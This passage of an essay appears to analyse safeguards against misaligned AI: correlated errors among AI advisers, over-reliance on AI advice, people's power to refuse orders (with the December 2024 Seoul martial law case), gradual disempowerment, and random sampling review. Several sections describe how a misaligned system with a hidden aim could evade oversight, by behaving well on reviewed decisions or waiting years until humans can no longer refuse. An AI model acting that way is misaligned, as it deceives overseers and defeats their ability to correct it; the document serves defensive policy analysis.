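But an attacker can concentrate on a few people too. Someone with $100 million for bribes could offer $2.5 million to each of 40 officials, or $100 to each of a million clerks. A misaligned system could study 40 people's habits, families and past decisions, and learn which arguments convince each one. The government's spending has to keep pace with the attacker's efforts, and where a single person guards a route, the attacker needs to succeed only once.

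Vetting does much less to prevent failures that share a cause. The analyst in the Chinese ship case worked with classified intelligence and so had presumably passed a security check, but the check did not stop an honest person from trusting a chatbot. Forty carefully chosen officials could all believe the same false briefing, and other people might be less likely to question them because of their reputation for care.

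The vetting process could itself cause the roles to fail together. If one agency selects every official, its prejudices affect every role. If AI ranks the candidates, a misaligned system could favour people who seldom disagree with it. Separate bodies could choose and monitor different officials, using different tools, though this would duplicate some work.

Monitoring is also hardest to impose on the people who most need it. Forethought wants AI companies' security to hold even against their most senior executives, but those executives can demand exemptions by citing productivity, just as heads of state can cite national security. A legislature could make exemptions harder to get by appointing and paying the auditors itself. This would protect against an overreaching executive branch, but much less if the same party controlled both branches.

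## When many people make the same mistake

A single false briefing can mislead a few dozen officials, but misleading millions of people at once seems much harder. This is much of the appeal of the broad strategy, and an 18th-century theorem seems to support it.

The theorem, by the French mathematician Condorcet, concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Its two main conditions are that each voter is right more often than not and that the voters make their mistakes independently. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100% (Karge, 2026, *Bridging Dependence*).

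Majority voting can turn a small difference in individual accuracy into a large difference in group accuracy. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time in a group of 11, 84% in a group of 101 and 99.9% in a group of 1,001. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is wrong 99.9% of the time. An AI adviser that pushed voters toward the wrong answer could cause this drop from 55% to 45% by changing the minds of only ten voters in every hundred.

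Under the broad strategy, people such as clerks and doctors mostly decide their own cases rather than vote. Independence still helps, because only one person has to raise the alarm. If 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of noticing that a new AI system gives bad advice, and they notice independently, somebody almost certainly will. If they all see the same misleading evidence, the chance that anyone notices could be close to 1%.

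### How many independent judges a crowd contains

Real people's mistakes are neither independent nor identical. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two people, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same. If *n* people average their estimates of something, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* people has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while *m* independent people would have v/m. Setting these equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges.

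At a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 people count as about five independent ones. Ten people count as 3.6, so the other 990 add only about 1.4. The effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however large the crowd. At a correlation of 0.77, 1,000 people count as about 1.3.

The formula is exact only for averages, and only when everyone is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Correlation can do even more damage to the chance that somebody dissents. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. At a correlation of 0.2, they were all wrong on about one in 2,000, and at 0.5, about one in 66. Someone consulting them can't tell from their agreement alone whether they are right.

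### AI models that err together

People who decide alone already share some mistakes. They could share many more if they consult the same AI model, or different models with the same faults.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro calculated each model's errors by subtracting the known outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from its stated probability. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

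Spiro cites a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, which would make a crowd of 1,000 people worth between three and ten independent ones. But that range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. Part of the 0.77 may also reflect surprising outcomes. When something happens that every sensible forecaster thought unlikely, they all have large errors in the same direction, even if they share no flaw.

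Those models are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 newer ones and found average error correlations of 0.46 on a mixture of general and mathematical questions and 0.38 on a harder test. Chen scored answers as right or wrong, while Spiro scored forecasts, so these figures don't show that models have become more independent. At a correlation of 0.46, all 15 models together are worth about two independent ones. Using models from different companies helped only a little, since the correlation on the mixed questions was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones.

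Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Better models may make shared mistakes a bigger problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

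Some models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 within a large cluster of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that Grok 4 and one specially trained model made forecasts unlike those of the other leading models. An agency could therefore test several models and choose two that differ. But the test would only cover mistakes that somebody can recognise, so two models whose forecasts differ could still share a hidden aim.

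### An adviser with no official role

Suppose a country keeps 3,000 local planning officers, whose decisions include whether a new data centre may connect to the electricity grid. If most of them ask the same AI system whether the grid can cope, and that system has a hidden aim that favours more computing power, it can tilt thousands of decisions in the same direction. Each officer sees only one plausible answer about one site. A list of decision roles would still count the officers as 3,000 separate safeguards, even though the AI system has become a single point of failure. It needs no legal role to become one, and the risk is similar to that of one system briefing every senior official.

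*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes the same problem from an applicant's side. If several banks use similar models, someone who applies to all of them gets something closer to one chance than several. Kim and colleagues simulated this with job applications, with each of 20 firms interviewing its top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of that 20% were presumably weak applicants whom 20 careful managers would also have rejected, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

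Asking the AI again helps with some mistakes. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors due to chance in how a model learns from errors due to gaps in its data. Training the model again on the same data can fix the first kind. But if the data contain no examples of a rare group of qualified people, every version of the model may reject them. Similarly, if 3,000 officers each asked one model separately, its random errors would average out, but any aim it had in every conversation would still affect the overall result.

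Karge's paper shows that a little reliance on a shared adviser is enough to undo Condorcet's result. In the model, each person follows the adviser with some probability and otherwise decides alone. If the adviser is as accurate as the people, the correlation between any two people's votes is the square of that probability. If people follow the adviser half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and a group of any size is equivalent to at most four independent judges.

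The danger is clearer when the adviser gets a question wrong. Suppose 1,001 people vote, and each, deciding alone, would be right 60% of the time.

| How often each person follows the adviser | Chance that one person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | Over 99.99% |
| 10% of the time | 54% | 99.4% |
| 20% of the time | 48% | 10% |
| 30% of the time | 42% | Under 0.01% |

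The tipping point is one in six. Above it, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the adviser is wrong. More capable people can listen to the adviser more before reaching the tipping point, which rises to 44% if each would be right 90% of the time alone.

### How often people follow AI advice

In experiments, people follow AI advice much more often than one time in six. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

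When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better. People also followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

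The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier test got only 47% right, so participants often had little reason to prefer their own answer. A doctor or planning officer would usually know more about the question at hand. But the result of this experiment depended on feedback, and when misalignment is undetected, nobody has received the feedback that would reveal it. An adviser could also be right about everything people can check and mislead them only on questions whose answers emerge years later.

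Presenting an AI's advice better may not help people catch its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and overrode its wrong advice in only 35–44% of cases, depending on the interface. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

When someone says "I don't know", an organisation has a reason to look more closely, but AI advice can also remove this warning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI gave that answer less often and felt more confident. When no money depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so they must have given up some correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Paying them for accuracy reduced the effect, but much of it remained.

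Evidence from outside the laboratory is more reassuring, though weak. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards what the AI models would later predict, but that was because both were moving towards the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no significant effect of AI. The test had only 23% power, so it would have missed a real effect of the estimated size about three times in four. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to trust themselves.

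Spiro also found that before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters overestimated the likelihood of events in roughly the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five subjects and could be partly chance. If it holds up, the models learned some of their biases from people, and a person who consults one may get an answer that repeats their own mistake with more confidence.

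### When people rely on one another

Even without AI, adding people to a safeguard can weaken it. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

Sagan gave three reasons. Each new guard might be working for the terrorists, and one traitor could disable the whole force. Guards might also put in less effort because they expect others to do the job, which psychologists call social shirking. And managers who feel safer might take more risks. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Don Norman (2004) suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet nobody noticed that some switches were apparently upside down.

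*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) sets out a version of Sagan's shirking model in which a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Combined effectiveness falls to 56% with five guards and to zero with six.

Bunn shows that this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the total quickly approaches 100% and stays there. Extra guards can also make one another braver, because people are more likely to stand and fight if they expect to win, and a larger force makes it possible to require two people for any dangerous task. Bunn knew of no public data on which effect was stronger and suggested measuring it in mock attacks. In *How a System Backfires*,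 Ghaffarzadegan later ran a simulation, also with assumed numbers, and found that traitors could make a larger force less secure and that shirking made this worse, while overconfidence alone did not.

Shirking is most likely when several people check the same decision. A planning officer who decides on a site alone has no colleague to rely on, which favours the broad strategy over having many people sign off on one decision. But the officer can still rely on the AI, and an AI developer may assume that thousands of officers would notice if something were wrong.

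### The case for worrying less

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people worry too much about everyone using one algorithm. They mostly discuss hiring. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though using a single algorithm changes who those ten are.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms must exclude more people from work. It does not apply to harm from misaligned AI, because nothing fixes the number of fraudulent payments or bad medical decisions the way the number of jobs fixes the number of people hired.

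Their other arguments apply more widely. Human judges also share biases, such as a preference for attractive applicants, so replacing AI with people would not produce independent decisions. A shared system is easier to inspect, and a single correction applies everywhere it is used. One system can also combine many different algorithms. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, firms that all used the average of many independent scores hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own score.

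A shared adviser can improve ordinary decisions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate even though the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. But averaging the answers of several models removes only the errors that differ between them. If ten models have the same hidden aim, averaging their answers won't remove its influence. Easy inspection also helps little until somebody knows what to look for.

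Hedden and Raghavan themselves find one objection to a single algorithm fairly convincing, that it may stop people from learning. They simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may abandon it for good. Groups that didn't share information with each other were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option.

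The same reasoning applies to detecting a misaligned AI adviser. If every hospital follows one AI system's advice on doses, a slightly harmful dose becomes normal and there is nothing to compare it with. If some hospitals set doses independently, their patients' results could reveal the problem, even if no doctor suspected the AI.

### Judging first and knowing something different

People can keep some independence by making up their minds before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing human decisions about skin cancer, fake videos, criminal rearrests and other subjects. In all ten datasets, the rule did better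 than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

A hedge against misalignment has to work when the AI is wrong, however, and in those cases the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. The AI tended to make mistakes in cases that people also found hard, so the second person rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. People who received advice mostly kept their own opinion, and did so 80% of the time when they had been right and the AI disagreed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people resisted the unhelpful assistant about as well when they got feedback, and much less well when they didn't. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI did best, about five points better than those who got its advice.

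The procedure did better overall because the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. By Berger and colleagues' figures, it stops being the better choice if a mistake does more than about three times as much harm when the AI is wrong as when it is right. That could easily be true of a system with a harmful aim. An agency could keep the separate judgements but require both people to approve a dangerous action, and allow the AI only to block it.

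Independence helps most when people know things that the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI's estimates of a site's electricity demand are typically off by 10 megawatts. Averaging them with the estimates of a second, equally accurate AI, whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the first's, reduces the typical error to 9.4 megawatts. Averaging them instead with a planning officer's estimates reduces it to 9.0, even though the officer's errors are typically 40% larger than the AI's, because the correlation between their errors is only 0.1.

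That advantage lasts only while the officer keeps learning first-hand, for example by visiting the site and talking to the engineers who maintain the local substation. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to encourage this among firms, because a firm that finds good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks can hire them ahead of its rivals. A planning office has no rivals, and if its managers count only the applications it processes, site visits are an obvious cut. Without them, the officer will gradually come to repeat the AI's opinion.

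## The power to refuse to cooperate

An official who has become used to repeating an AI's opinion will catch few of its mistakes, but may still be able to stop it by withholding work it depends on. Nobody has to detect the AI's misalignment beforehand, as long as the people whose work it needs object to what they would have to do.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, builds a broader argument on this kind of dependence. It starts by claiming that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Some of the pressure on them to do so is deliberate, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The rest comes from their need for human work. For example, a company has to pay its workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things.

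The paper argues that the second kind of pressure matters more and is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Governments needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Ideas have also depended on people, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread on their own would not need human followers to survive.

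States that live on oil revenue partly show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. They tend to be less responsive to the public, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens. Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, though, so it can't show what would happen if a government didn't need them at all.

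The argument's next step is that AI replaces human work. The pressure that comes from needing people's work then disappears, and deliberate pressure weakens too. A strike costs an employer little if AI takes over the same day, and a consumer without wages has less to spend. People could keep the right to vote while politicians relied on AI to choose, draft and carry out laws. People would still have all their formal rights, but using them would have much less effect.

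Losses in one part of society could then spread to others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby against rules that protect workers. A government could tax AI and support everyone who had lost a job, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The paper concludes that if enough institutions drifted away from human interests together, people could permanently lose control of resources, perhaps even those they need to survive.

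None of this requires an AI that seeks power. But the same dependence on human cooperation also limits a misaligned AI that does seek power, for as long as it needs people to mine metals, repair power lines or carry out arrests.

The power to refuse is only a loose limit on states. The paper acknowledges that states relying entirely on human work have seized property and committed genocide. People are most likely to refuse when an order threatens themselves or those they care about. This gives little protection to a minority that the soldiers despise and whose work nobody needs.

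### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order needs *n* people, and each refuses with probability *r*. If they decide independently and one refusal is enough to stop the order, it goes through with probability

P = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, an order that needs five people to obey goes through 77% of the time, while one that needs 100 goes through only 0.6% of the time.

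| People the order needs | Goes through if nobody can be replaced | Goes through if each person has one substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 78% |

The last column shows how much the outcome depends on each person being indispensable. If a commander can replace anyone who refuses with one other person, who also refuses 5% of the time, an order that needs 100 people usually succeeds. If the commander instead needs only 90 of the 100, the order succeeds about 99% of the time, because more than ten people rarely refuse.

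To refuse a harmful order, people must also know what it is for. A misaligned system could divide a harmful project into 100 ordinary jobs, such as delivering chips and laying cables. If only ten of the workers could recognise the purpose, the order would be carried out 60% of the time.

Finally, the calculation assumes that no shared cause, such as one convincing lie, affects everyone's decision. At the extreme, all 100 might refuse together in 5% of cases and obey together in the rest. Each person would still refuse 5% of the time, but the order would succeed 95% of the time instead of 0.6%.

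### Seoul, December 2024

Nobody has measured how often people refuse such orders, but one night in South Korea is unusually well documented. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. A court later found that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*), and he appealed.

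*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several officers who refused or stalled. Helicopters carrying troops needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to enter Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because those requesting entry would not clearly explain why the helicopters were coming. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40 p.m. Lawmakers used the extra time to get there, and voted to lift martial law at 1:02 a.m.

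Colonel Kim didn't have to know about the president's plan. He only had to insist on an ordinary explanation before doing his part.

Sources differ on how much time he gained. Won puts the delay at 40 minutes, while the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the helicopters waited near the city for about 12 minutes and received clearance at about 11:11 p.m. The two figures may measure different intervals, since 25 minutes passed between the first refusal and that clearance. Whichever figure is right, the troops arrived 82 minutes before the vote, so the delay alone can't explain why they failed to stop it.

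Officers also slowed the troops down after they arrived. According to the Constitutional Court, Yoon told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, to break down the doors and drag out everyone inside. Kwak testified that he asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity, and that they said no. He then ordered the troops to go no further, according to *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Yoon's lawyer denied the president had used words like "drag them out".

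Troops also went to the National Election Commission with orders to seize computer servers. Won reports that all seven lawyers in the military's counterintelligence command objected that this would be illegal. No servers left the building, and a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times attributed this to the troops' passive resistance. One counterintelligence officer decided that the deployment was unlawful and turned back at a motorway rest stop.

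When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders only passively, according to an English translation of *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The refusals helped, but so did the crowd outside and the lawmakers who climbed over the wall. Most of the refusals only delayed an order, which was enough because a vote was coming that could end the operation. A 40-minute delay might achieve very little against a misaligned system that faced no such deadline.

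Officers who might face prosecution have a reason to describe slow obedience as refusal. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly. In August 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, arguing that he had sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and that his conduct was not a refusal. An earlier special prosecutor had concluded the opposite. According to *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, Cho's lawyers argued that he thought he was taking part in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill, but deliberately kept his troops back. If that is true, he kept them back without knowing what his orders were for.

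Many other people cooperated. The national police chief ignored an order to arrest lawmakers, by Won's account, but he also sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him for sending them, according to *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (Associated Press, 2025). One army corps stayed in its barracks after its legal director called the order illegal, while others sent troops. Weeks later, presidential guards illegally resisted Yoon's arrest, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026).

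### Needed workers and mandated workers

A needed worker does something that no other person or machine could take over in time. A mandated worker has a job because the law requires a person to do it, even if AI could take over immediately. The two may have the same job title, but only the needed worker can stop the work by leaving.

South Korean law required the Cabinet to deliberate before the president declared martial law. President Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before his declaration, and several later testified that he had only told them his decision. He didn't give nine others a proper chance to attend. As the journalist Kim reports, he later falsified the official proclamation to hide this. The courts punished him for it afterwards, but the Cabinet couldn't prevent the declaration, because he could announce it on television without them.

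A rough measure of workers' power is the daily cost of a stoppage multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace them. Suppose a strike by the engineers who run a port costs $10 million a day. If training new engineers takes 90 days, the strike could cost $900 million. If AI can take over within an hour, the strike could cost about $400,000.

A legal mandate to use human engineers extends the time they can disrupt the port by however long it takes to change or evade the law. If a minister can suspend the mandate by decree the next day, the engineers can impose a loss of about $10 million. If only a legislature can change it, after 60 days of debate, the loss rises to $600 million. The mandate gives workers this power only if the port obeys it during the dispute. A lock that opens only with an engineer's key would make the mandate harder to ignore.

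Colonel Kim's permission was also a legal requirement. The requirement delayed the helicopters because their crews waited for permission, so its effect depended on other people whose work the operation needed. If AI had been flying the helicopters, the result would have depended on whether the AI also treated the rule as binding, and nobody could have been sure of that if its misalignment was undetected.

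*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that rules requiring human involvement will mostly be stopgaps. The more money or military strength companies and governments lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to get around it.

Humans can also come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. A hospital director who could stop the AI only by closing the wards would rarely do so. The paper suggests keeping independent backup systems, maintaining staff skills, and rehearsing the switch away from the AI.

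### How long the power lasts

Doing work that AI can't yet do gives people power only until AI can do it. Suppose an order needs 100 people, each of whom refuses 5% of the time, and AI takes over ten of their jobs each year. After five years the order still fails 92% of the time. After nine years it fails 40% of the time, and after ten no one is left to refuse. Most of the protection disappears near the end, so several years of automation might seem to have done no harm.

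Wages could be just as misleading. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The people doing the remaining work might feel more valuable than ever shortly before they lost their power to refuse. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people easier to do without.

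Refusing to cooperate can lead a government to replace people with AI sooner. The paper notes that AI systems a government successfully controls don't challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to leaders who value control. A president planning another attempt like the one in Seoul might begin by automating airspace control and the military's legal office.

A misaligned system that expected people to become unnecessary would also have a reason to wait. It could behave well for ten years and act once no one could stop it by refusing to cooperate. Until then, the power to refuse would give researchers time to discover the system's hidden aim, but that time is valuable only if they use it. Because such a system would behave well while it waited, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence that people could safely give up the power.

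Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let things go so far. He criticises scenarios of gradual decline for including feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that slows it, such as organised resistance. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, and he expects the prospect of very powerful AI to provoke serious conflict before such AI arrives.

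The crowd outside the Assembly in Seoul supports Jedlička's view that people don't simply watch. But he shows that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed, and its chances depend on how much work AI is doing at the time. A general strike could stop a country if AI does a third of the work, but would only be a demonstration if AI does all of it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could help a government prevent even that.

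### Would aligned AI leave the problem?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the argument for gradual disempowerment. Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power rather than everyone losing it.

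On the economy, he replies that people will still own capital after their wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. Owners with money could also decide what kind of culture AI produces. He accepts that this could leave wealth in very few hands, but that is different from humanity losing control.

He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of major states and AI companies would lose power if their AI were aligned. They could ask truthful advisers what was about to happen, and only a few dozen leaders would have to agree to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

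Davidson disagrees most strongly about whether people should keep making the decisions at all. He argues that people can be selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do, so refusing to hand over control to it could be "a grave mistake". He adds that if the decline really were gradual, people would understand it better as it happened and could respond then, with AI's help.

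Kulveit and colleagues answer that each AI system could do what its user asked while society moved away from what people want. An AI aligned with a ministry's targets isn't necessarily aligned with the citizens the ministry serves. People would receive income from capital or from taxes on AI only as long as the state protected property and shared the revenue, and the state would no longer need those people. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 conference version of the paper, they repeated that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient".

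David Duvenaud gives the example of an arms race in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If every side had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to make irreversible threats, or weaker sides might fear a deal too complicated for them to judge. Duvenaud isn't certain which would happen, but he thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter at the same time.

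Davidson's case is persuasive about the few people at the top, who would have power and a motive to keep it, but it is much less comforting for everyone else. He grants that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to serve them, so losing the power to refuse would still leave most people much worse off.

The two sides also disagree less when AI is misaligned. Davidson agrees that competition would then push people to rely on misaligned systems and that wealth, formal authority and honest advice would protect them less. He advises handing over control once there is strong evidence of deep alignment, but a system with a well-hidden aim could produce much of the same evidence. If people wait until the problem is obvious, they may already have lost the ability to withhold their work.

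### Where people should stay needed

Keeping people necessary costs more than just keeping them present. A country has to either forgo the systems that would replace them or build those systems so that they can't run without people, and accept slower or more expensive work. Suppose that replacing a worker with AI would save $20,000 a year. Keeping 30 million workers necessary would then cost $600 billion a year, while keeping 600,000 soldiers, police officers, court staff and infrastructure engineers necessary would cost $12 billion.

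Keeping humans in a few critical decisions could provide most of the protection against a sudden, violent takeover. Someone has to seize buildings, make arrests and keep the power on, and a million shop assistants can't prevent that by refusing to work. If an attack needs all of 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the order to attack will fail more than 99% of the time, and having more human workers elsewhere would hardly change those odds.

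Armed forces are the hardest of these to keep human, because a foreign army that relies on AI may be faster. But most of the danger at home comes from forces that can occupy a city or arrest politicians, so a country could automate missile defence and still require human soldiers and human crews for armed vehicles. Police and courts face much less pressure to automate, because faster judges don't help a foreign rival win a war. Infrastructure falls in between, because expensive electricity can drive factories abroad.

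However, needing people in a few professions may not protect the rest of society from slow neglect. A government could pay soldiers and police well and ignore everyone else, as some oil states do. Kulveit and colleagues observe that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its security forces come from. This restraint is stronger if recruits come from every region and class, serve for a few years and return to ordinary life. It is weak if they belong to a privileged group that lives apart.

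The risk of slow neglect is therefore the best argument for keeping people needed throughout the economy. A state that depends on millions of nurses, builders and teachers has to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its soldiers think. But keeping people needed across the economy also costs the most, and competition will probably remove them from these jobs first. A law that kept people in jobs AI could do would preserve their pay, which matters, but very little of their power to refuse.

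People who can stop harmful orders can also stop good ones. If an order needs all of 100 people, and each wrongly refuses one legitimate order in 1,000, about one legitimate order in ten fails. Police might refuse to protect an unpopular minority, or soldiers might refuse to obey a new government that had won an election fairly. A country can reduce this danger by allowing substitutes for routine work, such as repairing a substation, while keeping people indispensable for acts such as firing on a crowd or arresting a legislator.

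## Combining critical roles with wide sampling

A country can combine the two approaches by giving people permanent, indispensable roles in a few decisions that nobody can undo, such as launching a missile or publishing a powerful AI model. AI makes most of the other decisions, and people review a small random sample of them. People also keep making some ordinary decisions themselves, so that somebody will still be qualified to fill the critical roles in 15 years.

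Suppose the government has 10,000 hours of review for a million AI decisions and puts 8,000 of those hours into critical roles and 2,000 into sampling.

### What a random sample can find

With 2,000 hours, reviewers can spend an hour on each of 2,000 decisions. Let *r* be the share of decisions in which the AI acts wrongly, and *q* the share of those that a reviewer would notice. The chance of finding at least one in *n* reviews is

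P = 1 − (1 − rq)ⁿ

If the AI acts wrongly in 0.5% of decisions and a reviewer notices 30% of those, each review has a 0.15% chance of finding a wrong decision. Over 2,000 reviews, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If the AI acts wrongly only once in a million decisions, the chance over the same number of reviews is about 0.06%.

| Wrong decisions per million | Chance of finding at least one |
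|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 45% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.06% |

More money would do little to improve the last row. Reviewing each of the million decisions for an hour would take about 600 full-time staff, and they would still have only a 30% chance of noticing the one that mattered. Sampling can find common faults, but guarding against a rare, grave act requires a person at a point the act has to pass through.

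The 30% is an assumption, and a hidden aim could be much harder to notice. If reviewers noticed only 3% of wrong decisions, the chance in the top row would fall to 26%, and they would need about 20,000 hours to raise it back to 95%. A clean result is also weak evidence. If reviewers who notice 30% of wrong decisions find nothing in 2,000 reviews, the AI could still be acting wrongly in up to about 0.5% of decisions, at the 95% confidence level.

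Reviewers would expect to find only about three of the 5,000 wrong decisions, so stopping those three achieves almost nothing. The benefit comes from fixing the AI afterwards. If reviewers spread their work evenly over the year, the AI makes about 1,600 wrong decisions on average before they find the first, so an immediate fix would prevent the other 3,400. But somebody has to recognise the first find as a sign of a wider fault. If managers treat it as a one-off and act only on the third, the fix will come after about a year on average.

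The sample should be drawn after the AI has made its decisions, since a system that can predict which ones people will review can behave well in those and badly in the rest. People should also draw the sample themselves, because an AI that picks it could leave out decisions that reviewers would object to. The method can be as simple as using public lottery numbers.

A random sample can still cover some kinds of decision more heavily than others. In the survey that Ye and colleagues studied, the hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest by their measure. Their square-root rule would give the hardest question about three times as many human answers if the two were equally important and cost the same. In simulated data, their method, which learns the difficulties as answers come in, matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. A benefits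 agency could review more disability claims than changes of address. But it should give every kind of decision some chance of review, because a misaligned system could otherwise do harm in the kinds that are never reviewed without being caught.

### Keeping enough skilled people

Critical roles need experienced people, who get their experience from ordinary work. Suppose a country has 40 critical roles and each official serves eight years, so five leave every year. Candidates need 15 years of experience, and one in 20 people who have it is both suitable and willing. To replace the officials who leave, the country needs 100 people each year to reach 15 years of experience.

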